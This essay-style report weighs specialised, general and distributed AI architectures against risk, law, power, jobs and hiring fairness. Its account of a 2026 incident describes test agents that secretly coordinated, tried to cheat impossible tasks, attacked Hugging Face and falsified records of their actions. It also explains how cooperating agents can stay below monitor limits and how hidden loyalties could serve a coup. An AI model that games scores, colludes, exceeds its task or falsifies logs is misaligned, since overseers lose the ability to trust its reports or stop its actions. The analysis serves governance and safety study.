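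One big advantage of the ten models is that their flaws differ, so a strange message that causes one to fail will usually leave most of the others working. If every hotel, bank and hospital uses the same model, that message can disrupt them all on the same morning. Still, models from different suppliers share many errors, so buying from ten suppliers provides less protection than it would if their errors were unrelated.

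A company can limit a general model's permissions because they are set in the product built around it. The travel company can let the model write to customers but leave refunds to its employees. But the model's developer can't rely on all of its own customers to be so careful.

Stopping a single model is technically simple because its supplier can withdraw it everywhere at once. But every customer would then lose it at the same time, so the supplier may hesitate over a fault that has so far affected only a few people. This hesitation will grow with the number of hospitals that depend on the model. Customers who keep a second system ready make it easier for the supplier to withdraw the model.

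Tomašev and colleagues accept that testing suits a single system, because its developer can confirm what it can do and add safeguards before release. But they suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because an overseer can watch and block the channels that carry messages and payments between agents, whereas nobody can see clearly what happens inside a large model.

### The Hugging Face incident

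A network's channels help an overseer only if the overseer knows they exist. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

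OpenAI had planned for thousands of separate agents, but the agents formed a distributed system. Some specialised in parts of the work, and others organised it. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. According to Wijk and colleagues, the group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone.

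Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of the trouble. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents mainly wanted to cheat their way to a passing score. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face chiefly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. Either way, the effort was pointless, because the agents were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

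This evidence counts somewhat against Drexler's view of bounded tasks, because each agent had a narrow goal and still acted well outside it. But the agents that caused most of the trouble were allowed an enormous amount of reasoning, so they lacked the bounds on time and resources that Drexler asks for. A rule that let an agent report a task as impossible and stop might have prevented much of the damage. OpenAI now rewards its models for doing this in training.

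OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach about a week after it happened, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, though there had been earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. Staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Much of the later intrusion took only 13 hours.

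OpenAI had software that reads its models' written reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour, but wasn't running it on this test. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident, so they may do worse on the next one. The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which is a problem for any monitor that relies on such records.

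The agents also lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. When the company later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. A reduction of that size may still be too small for a swarm, because one agent can start something that hundreds of others join. Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards cut the chance of an agent starting such a group from one in 100 to one in 10,000. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is still

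$$1 - 0.9999^{20{,}000} \approx 86\%.$$

Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join, and a few tried to stop it. Others had doubts but dropped them after another agent told them to go ahead. Understanding AI warns of such groupthink. It also warns that agents trained to cooperate may trust strangers' agents on the open internet.

Human oversight alone would not have been enough. The agents produced 70,000 messages and files in five days. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to read them. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report, although they say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

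OpenAI's new rules depend less on somebody deciding to intervene. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also plans clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also describes plans to centralise the company's response to incidents. A central team could have connected the warning in May with those in June and July.

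### Four layers of protection for a network

OpenAI owned all the agents and the computers they ran on, so it could stop them once it understood what was happening. A network that spans many companies has no single owner who could do this. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for such a network, because they assume no single measure will be enough.

Market design sets the rules under which agents deal with each other. Agents would trade inside a controlled environment, with gates between it and the rest of the world. Each would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner, and would leave a deposit that it loses if it behaves maliciously. A tiny tax on messages would discourage spam. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent booking travel would pay one cent to ask ten hotels for a quote and $10 to ask ten thousand. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt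 trading if activity suddenly rose.

This layer can't catch everything, because a market is useful only if it affects the world outside. Any channel that lets an agent act outside the controlled environment, such as by booking a real room, is also a possible leak. Human approval of these actions would help until the agents produced more requests than people could read. Safety checks also take time and computation, so careless agents may undercut careful ones unless customers will pay extra for a safety certificate.

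The second layer consists of minimum standards for each agent, including resistance to malicious messages and a reliable way to stop it. Stopping one agent may not stop its work. If an agent delegates to three others, each of those delegates to three more, and this happens four times in all, then

$$1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121$$

agents are working on the job, and switching off the first leaves 120. The network therefore has to keep track of who has delegated what to whom. Even then, standards for single agents can't catch harm that comes from the combination, such as the delivery vans' traffic jam.

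Monitoring is supposed to catch that kind of harm. Software would watch the whole network for warning signs such as secret price-fixing, a few agents acquiring most of the computing power, or a sudden jump in what a group can do. But agents may learn to stay just below any fixed limit. If an alarm goes off when one agent sends 1,000 messages a minute, ten cooperating agents can send 900 each without setting it off. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want hidden limits that change over time, as in a financial audit. Monitors may still miss a harm that builds up slowly or that nobody has thought to look for, and it is unclear how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones.

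Regulation adds outside authority through liability rules, compulsory standards, insurance and limits on how much power one group of agents can gather. An insurer could refuse to cover an agent that lacks proper controls, which would keep the agent out of the market before it did any harm. But courts mostly act after harm has occurred, and they have little power over an owner in a country with weaker rules. Regulation also needs some central institutions, such as the register of identities, and anyone who took control of them could switch off the protections or use them against competitors.

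The layers may also fail together. The circuit breakers, monitors and courts all depend on accurate records of what agents did, so an agent that can falsify its records weakens three of the four layers. Tomašev and colleagues propose a shared ledger in which nobody can change old entries, but an agent could still make a false entry. The records should come from the systems that carry out the actions, such as the bank that makes a payment, and not from the agents that request them.

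Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures are only proposals, and they recommend starting with narrow, controllable markets. Their claim that networks may be easier to govern is about networks that someone has designed to be governed. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, however, built their own channel, so nobody had put controls on it.

### What the law covers

Some existing laws cover AI systems based on how much computation a developer used to train the model, and others based on what a customer uses the system for.

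| Law | What it covers | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Broad models, as a guide those above $10^{23}$ training operations | Technical documents, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | General-purpose models, by presumption those above $10^{25}$ operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
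| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Uses such as hiring, credit decisions and marking exams, whatever the model's size | Risk management, records, human oversight, accuracy |
| California's SB 53 | Models above $10^{26}$ operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of models above a similar threshold, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

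The bank's loan program is far too small to meet any computation threshold, but it falls under the EU's rules on high-risk uses because it decides who gets credit. Most of the duties under those rules apply only from December 2027 or later. A frontier model falls under the rules for large models even if people use it only to plan holidays. The two approaches work well together when a system is either a narrow program in a sensitive job or one very large model.

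The EU's duty to report may not have covered most of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack. According to The Next Web, the duties on models with systemic risk begin once a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the internal model that carried out most of the attack. This is a journalist's reading that no court has tested. OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, so the duty might still apply to some of the incident.

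California's law goes somewhat further by requiring large developers to summarise for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But most of the incidents they have to report involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and an attack that only steals data may not count.

### A network below every threshold

Suppose ten companies each train a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so each model uses

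$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 2.7 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, about a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The models have different strengths, and agents based on them form a patchwork that can do work none of them could do alone.

Under EU law, each company has to document its own model, but none has to test for systemic risks. Training the ten models took $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations in total, well above the EU threshold, but the law doesn't add up the training of separate companies' models. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users, but here only the network has the worrying ability. The two state laws don't apply either. Even if they counted the models together, it would take 38 such models to reach their threshold of $10^{26}$ operations.

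Which rules apply depends on what the network is used for. If a bank buys it as a finished product to decide on loans, the rules for high-risk uses apply to the company that supplies it. That company then has to show that the whole system is accurate and that people can oversee it. The whole system is the right level at which to test a network. If the same network plans holidays or writes software, those rules don't apply. If the agents find each other without anyone selling the combination, it may be unclear who the supplier is.

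The gap mainly concerns mixed networks of medium-sized models. If all ten agents were copies of one frontier model, its developer would have the full duties, even if customers adapted the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes over the legal role of provider only if it uses more than about a third of the original training computation. A travel company that tunes a model on its old letters uses far less. The Hugging Face incident is little evidence that such networks are dangerous, since the model that drove it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

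But the gap will probably grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{25}$ operations to train today could be matched in two years with about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$, far below the threshold. The thresholds also count only training, so a company that runs 10,000 copies of a model is in the same legal position as one that runs a single copy, even though many copies working together can do things that one can't.

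Legislators could instead base the duties on what a system can do when all its parts work together. Testing this is more expensive than counting operations and gives a less certain answer, and nobody can do it before the network exists. It would be more practical to start with duties on whoever runs an orchestrator or agent marketplace above a certain size, because that operator can see the connections and cut them. The rule would not cover a network with no central operator, where the EU and the states currently have no obvious person to regulate.

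### Who pays when many companies take part

A network can also leave nobody with enough reason to prevent harm. Suppose five companies supply agents for a booking service, and there is a 10% chance that the service will cause $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, and any one company could prevent it by spending $30,000 on better checks. If a court would divide the damages equally, each company expects to pay $20,000. None will spend $30,000 to save itself $20,000, even though the five together would save a net $70,000.

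If the law or a contract makes one company pay all the damages, that company expects to lose $100,000 and has good reason to buy the checks. For the most dangerous systems, Aguirre instead proposes joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the whole amount from any company involved. This protects the victim if four of the five companies go bankrupt. But if the companies can divide the bill among themselves afterwards, each still expects to pay $20,000 and may still not buy the checks.

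Tomašev and colleagues see a precedent in company law, where a court can hold a company liable for a harmful decision without working out how much each of hundreds of employees contributed. The same could work for a group of agents if the law treated it as one body. But unlike a company, a network that forms for one afternoon has no name, list of directors or money to pay damages unless somebody requires them in advance.

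For accountability, the number of owners matters more than the number of agents. Agents can't pay damages, but their owners can. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, but all of them belonged to OpenAI, so the authorities knew whom to ask. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general demanded more information from the company and that Alabama's issued a subpoena. Language can obscure even a clear case like this. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that critics objected to talk of agent "civilizations" because it drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility. The column defends such metaphors as a way to help people understand the danger, and they can do that, but they don't identify who is liable.

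Investigating an incident is hard even when only one company is involved. METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded and which parts of the training caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. If five companies were involved, each would hold only part of that record and might have a reason to keep it private. Before the travel company connects its agents to anyone else's, its contract should therefore settle who keeps the records, who can stop the service and who pays if a family arrives and has no room.

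## Judging the effects on power, work and fairness

A family whose hotel has no room for them can complain to the travel company, but many of the people AI affects have no contract with anyone involved. They include clerks whose jobs disappear and applicants whom a program turns down. What happens to them depends partly on the AI's architecture and partly on who owns it, and either can change without the other.

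| | One owner | Many owners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialised | One vendor's hiring programs, with a separate one for each client | Fraud detectors that banks build for themselves |
| General-purpose | A model that only its developer can run | An open model such as Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download |
| Distributed | The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face | The booking agents of rival hotels and airlines |

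We can test whether an effect comes from a system's architecture or its ownership by imagining changing the owner but not the system. If one company bought all the hotels, room prices would probably rise even if every booking agent stayed the same, so that effect comes from ownership.

### How one leading system could concentrate power

Anyone who seizes a country needs soldiers to obey, officials to collect taxes and engineers to keep the power stations running. Coups often fail because too many of these people refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing these people's work. A head of government could openly commission AI systems for the army and civil service that obey him personally. A few employees of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to the models it helps to build.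 A small group with sole access to a far better system could use it to plan a coup or break into its opponents' networks.

Suppose a coup needs 100 officials to cooperate, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is $0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%$. If the plotters can replace them with 100 copies of one model, and there is a 5% chance that its developer trained it to refuse, the plotters get full cooperation 95% of the time. Real officials influence one another's decisions, so the true difference is smaller. Using identical copies can also protect the public, because if the model reliably refuses to help with a coup, every copy will refuse.

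A general-purpose architecture makes a hidden loyalty more dangerous because the army, the tax office and the police may all use the same model. If separate teams built specialised systems, anyone planting such a loyalty would have to tamper with each one. But a ruler who openly controls all the government's systems doesn't need to tamper with them, and a thousand obedient specialised systems would serve him about as well as one general model. An open model would end a small group's exclusive access to it, though few people could afford the computers to run 10,000 copies.

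One objection is that no company has kept a long lead, since rivals caught up with GPT-4. Plotters with a lead of a few months would have to act quickly, and they would still need soldiers or robots. The objection would be much weaker if automated AI research let one company pull far ahead.

Plotters would also have to trust their AI with enormous power while excluding most of the people who could check it, so they might end up handing the country to the AI. That risk should worry them, but everyone else would lose power either way. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to test models for hidden loyalties and to share access to the strongest systems among several parties. Both measures would be useful whatever the architecture.

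### How people could lose influence without a coup

Spreading AI among many competing owners makes a coup harder. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could still lose control, even if nobody plots anything and no AI system seeks power.

Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can run without people. In the United States, pay for work accounts for about 60% of the economy and consumer spending for about 70%. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose their main source of income. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

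Competition drives this process, much as Gwern expects it to turn tools into agents. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff but face few such costs for AI. Students who expect machines to take over a profession stop training for it, which leaves employers more dependent on the machines. Companies that profit from this can use their money to influence politics and public opinion.

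People might lose influence over the economy even as they get richer. Suppose people direct 90% of all spending today and AI systems direct the rest. If human spending grows by 2% a year and AI spending by 20%, then after 30 years people will spend 81% more than they do now but direct only about 6% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

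The argument depends on AI covering nearly all human work, because only then would it make people unnecessary. A general model might do that, and so might a sufficiently complete network. Earlier machines took over only narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and a calculator still needs somebody who knows which sum to do. The argument depends much less on who owns the AI, because citizens with shares in every AI company could keep their incomes and still lose their say over investment and hiring.

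*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war or a strict ban could interrupt that progress, but it would prevent these scenarios only if it came before AI could replace most workers.

A more serious objection is that AI systems have human owners. If the systems do what their owners want, power passes from most people to the owners rather than away from humanity as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could oversee AI work that is so fast, large and complex, and expect firms that insist on close oversight to fall behind. This is convincing for share trading but less so for closing a factory, which takes months anyway. The historical evidence so far also supports the objection, since the share of the American economy that goes to workers has stayed close to 60% through more than a century of automation. Kulveit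 and colleagues reply that no earlier technology competed with people at almost every kind of thinking.

The remedies for the two dangers can conflict. Breaking up a dominant AI company would make a coup harder but might also intensify the competition that pushes people out of decisions. A rule that applied to every competitor, such as requiring human approval for large investments, would avoid that problem, though companies in other countries might ignore it.

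### What happens to jobs

A clerk spends six hours a day reading invoices, entering figures and looking for duplicates. She spends another two hours connecting these tasks, which means deciding what to do first, chasing missing documents and passing results to colleagues. If specialised programs take over the six hours, a quarter of the work remains. When a share $h$ of the original labour still needs a person and demand grows by a factor $D$,

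$$\frac{\text{jobs after}}{\text{jobs before}} = h \times D.$$

With $h = \tfrac{1}{4}$, every clerk keeps her job only if demand quadruples. That is unlikely for invoices but possible for software, where lower prices may create many new uses. If an agent also takes over the connecting work and leaves each clerk ten minutes of approvals in an eight-hour day, demand would have to grow to 48 times its original level.

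A distributed system can take over this work just as a general agent can. In the financial report example from Tomašev and colleagues, the orchestrator did roughly the work of a junior manager. With specialised programs, the clerk therefore keeps the remaining two hours of work only as long as nobody adds an orchestrator.

Those two hours may not make a good job either. El-Mhamdi and colleagues review research showing that extreme division of labour bores people and harms their health. They point out that software doesn't suffer in this way, so it makes more sense to specialise machines than people. But someone who spends all day fixing the gaps between a dozen narrow programs may have a very fragmented job.

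Who gains depends partly on who owns the programs. A self-employed bookkeeper who buys them can take on four times as many clients and keep the extra income, while an employer can dismiss three out of four clerks and keep the savings.

Evidence from 2025 suggests that AI is reducing employment among people starting their careers. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen first reported in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI tended to automate tasks rather than assist people. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini followed about 285,000 American firms and found that firms adopting generative AI hired fewer junior staff than other firms but continued to increase their senior employment.

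In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to official records and found that using chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours. They could rule out average changes of more than about 1%. This is compatible with the American results if firms respond at first by hiring fewer beginners, because the pay and hours of people who already have jobs would hardly change.

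None of these studies can show which architecture matters, because they measure exposure to AI or its adoption without separating firms with narrow tools from firms whose agents also coordinate the work. The Danish data end before the most capable agents appeared. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also explain part of the fall among young programmers. A better test would follow dispatchers and project coordinators, who mostly coordinate other people's work. If breadth matters, the number of these jobs should fall in firms that buy agents but not in firms that buy narrow tools.

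### One model and ten employers

Hiring gives the clearest evidence on fairness. Suppose each of ten employers rejects 40% of applicants before the interview, and 10,000 people apply to all ten. If the employers decide independently, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten is $0.4^{10} \approx 0.01\%$, so about one applicant gets no interview. If all ten use the same program with the same criteria, 4,000 applicants get no interview and the other 6,000 get ten each. Applicants average six interviews each either way, so no employer could see the problem in its own records.

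Researchers call shared use of the same or similar programs an algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of farming a single crop, which one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) examines whether firms themselves are better off sharing an accurate program or relying on their own less accurate judgements.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. The records came from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games measuring traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. Pymetrics owned hundreds of specialised models, each trained for one client on the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role.

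On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all of them, compared with about 3% if every decision had been independent and had the average rejection rate. Among people who applied to ten, 4% were rejected from all of them, compared with about 0.02%. These comparisons are rough because people who apply to ten positions may choose more selective ones. Bommasani and colleagues accounted for this by using each position's own rejection rate, and still found more people rejected from every position than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

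The specialised models rejected the same people partly because they used the same information. An applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, and any other pymetrics model could use them. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that systems with shared components would produce more uniform outcomes, and the repeated rejections fit that idea.

Some of the people rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of their ability. But when pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52 of them. Most people can't apply for 495 jobs. If applicants applied only to positions that shared applicants with their own, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. They would have needed 10 if the decisions had been independent.

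Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and found that rejections were close to independent. They take this to suggest that the excess comes from central screening, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier researchers designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and employers would agree about some of them even without shared software.

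When one company owns many specialised models, its combined figures can also hide unfairness in individual models. Pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants overall. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, and American regulators may investigate when it falls below 0.8. But Bommasani and colleagues found statistically significant ratios below 0.8 in 10.6% of the positions they could test, and these positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. A regulator therefore has to test each specialised model separately.

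Using models with different owners doesn't stop the same person from being rejected repeatedly either. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had general models from ten companies choose between two invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time. If each model had tossed a coin, about 1% of candidates ($11/1024$) would have been excluded. With the raw models, 5.6% were excluded, and this rose to 17.3% after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant.

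Most of this rise isn't evidence of unfairness. Post-training made the models better at matching qualifications to jobs, so they agreed more often on which of two candidates was stronger and rejected the other. The effect of age is harder to defend. Bone and colleagues changed only the name and graduation year on a profile, yet the trained models excluded 20.1% of candidates in the older group and 14.5% in the younger one. In eight of the ten models, post-training had shifted decisions against older candidates.

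A mixture of models is still much better than one shared model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. That figure would be 75% if every employer used the same model, and 0.3% ($0.75^{20}$) if each chose at random.

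### The case for shared screening

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue for counting jobs rather than interviews. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten end up without one however the employers choose. Employers who rank candidates identically still hire different people, because once the first has hired the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up. Using the same hiring program changes who goes without a job but has little effect on how many people do.

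They also doubt that sharing a program makes it more likely that a whole group will be excluded. If each program ranked some group last, a shared program would exclude that group completely, while separate programs might each reject a different group. But if no program is that biased, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, while separate ones still could through an unlucky combination of rankings. Bias may also be easier to find and correct in one ranking than in the combined effect of ninety.

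Some applicants gain from a shared model. In another simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, each employer had one job to fill. The people who found work got jobs they liked more when all employers used the same model, because the top candidates had several offers to choose from. A shared model also reduced the advantage of people with time to apply widely. Sending thirty applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of a job under a shared model, but increased it sevenfold when employers chose at random.

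The argument about numbers is correct for a single round of hiring, but people look for work more than once. If the same 100 people compete every year and the shared ranking never changes, the same ten are always unemployed. If the rankings are instead drawn at random each year, the chance that a given person is unemployed five years in a row is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. Long unemployment uses up savings and damages health, so the same total amount of unemployment does more harm when it always falls on the same people.

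Hedden and Raghavan think the loss of information is a stronger objection. When employers use different rankings, the mistakes in one can be corrected by another. If they all use the same ranking, unusual candidates may never get a chance to show that they can do the job. Employers could recover some of this information by combining many programs into one shared ranking, but it is unclear whether this would work in practice.

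### A few suppliers or many neglected systems

When many organisations rely on the same software, a single failure can also disrupt all of them. More than 60% of the hundred largest American companies and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used the hiring vendor HireVue in 2023. A long outage there could delay hiring at thousands of employers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues think the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's online email service, which targeted American institutions, may have endangered all of the company's cloud customers.

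Small separate systems may fail more often than a large shared one, but fewer users lose service at once. Suppose 1,000 clinics share a supplier whose service works 99.9% of the time. They all lose service for the same nine or so hours a year. If each clinic ran its own system and kept it working 99% of the time, each would lose about 88 hours, but on average only ten would be down at once and their patients could go elsewhere. Sharing a supplier therefore reduces the average clinic's downtime but puts the region at greater risk of a general breakdown.

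Separate systems also need separate repairs. A single supplier can correct a dangerous flaw for everyone in a day, but if each of the 1,000 clinics must install the correction itself and 90% do, 100 are still exposed. Even a narrow component can become one that everyone depends on and hardly anyone maintains. In 2014, researchers found a serious flaw, called Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, a free encryption program with one full-time developer. The flaw had been there for two years and exposed about half a million web servers.

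The advantage of narrow components is that customers can replace them if different suppliers build to the same standard. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite the AT Protocol, which divides a social network into parts such as data storage, message labelling and the selection of posts. Different organisations can run each part, so users who dislike one company's selection can switch to another's without losing their messages. Such switching requires open standards as well as specialisation, because a vendor can make narrow programs that work only with its own products.

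General models are often better for access. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) observes that few institutions can afford to build their own automated screening systems, so they share suppliers. A village clinic can't pay for a specialised model to translate between its doctor's language and a patient's rare dialect, but a general model may do it at almost no extra cost. The clinic can keep using an open model after the developer raises its prices or closes down, but if only the developer can run the model, the clinic depends on that company for a service no one else offers.

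El-Mhamdi and colleagues also connect specialisation with two political principles. Under the separation of powers, different bodies make laws, carry them out and judge cases. Subsidiarity leaves each problem to the lowest authority that can deal with it, such as a town council instead of a ministry. They would like AI systems to have similarly limited roles and powers.

These principles support separate control more than narrow ability. El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that each member of a federation handles most of the business of government, and that a federation can still confine faults and corruption to one place. They also think company towns failed partly because company practices replaced national law, which could have happened even if the company had hired a specialist for every service.

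Institutions can also be formally separate but share a model. A tax office might use a language model to assess returns, and a tribunal might use the same model to review appeals. If the model misreads the rule on home offices, a taxpayer who appeals gets the same wrong answer. Two narrow tax programs built from the same data could also share an error.
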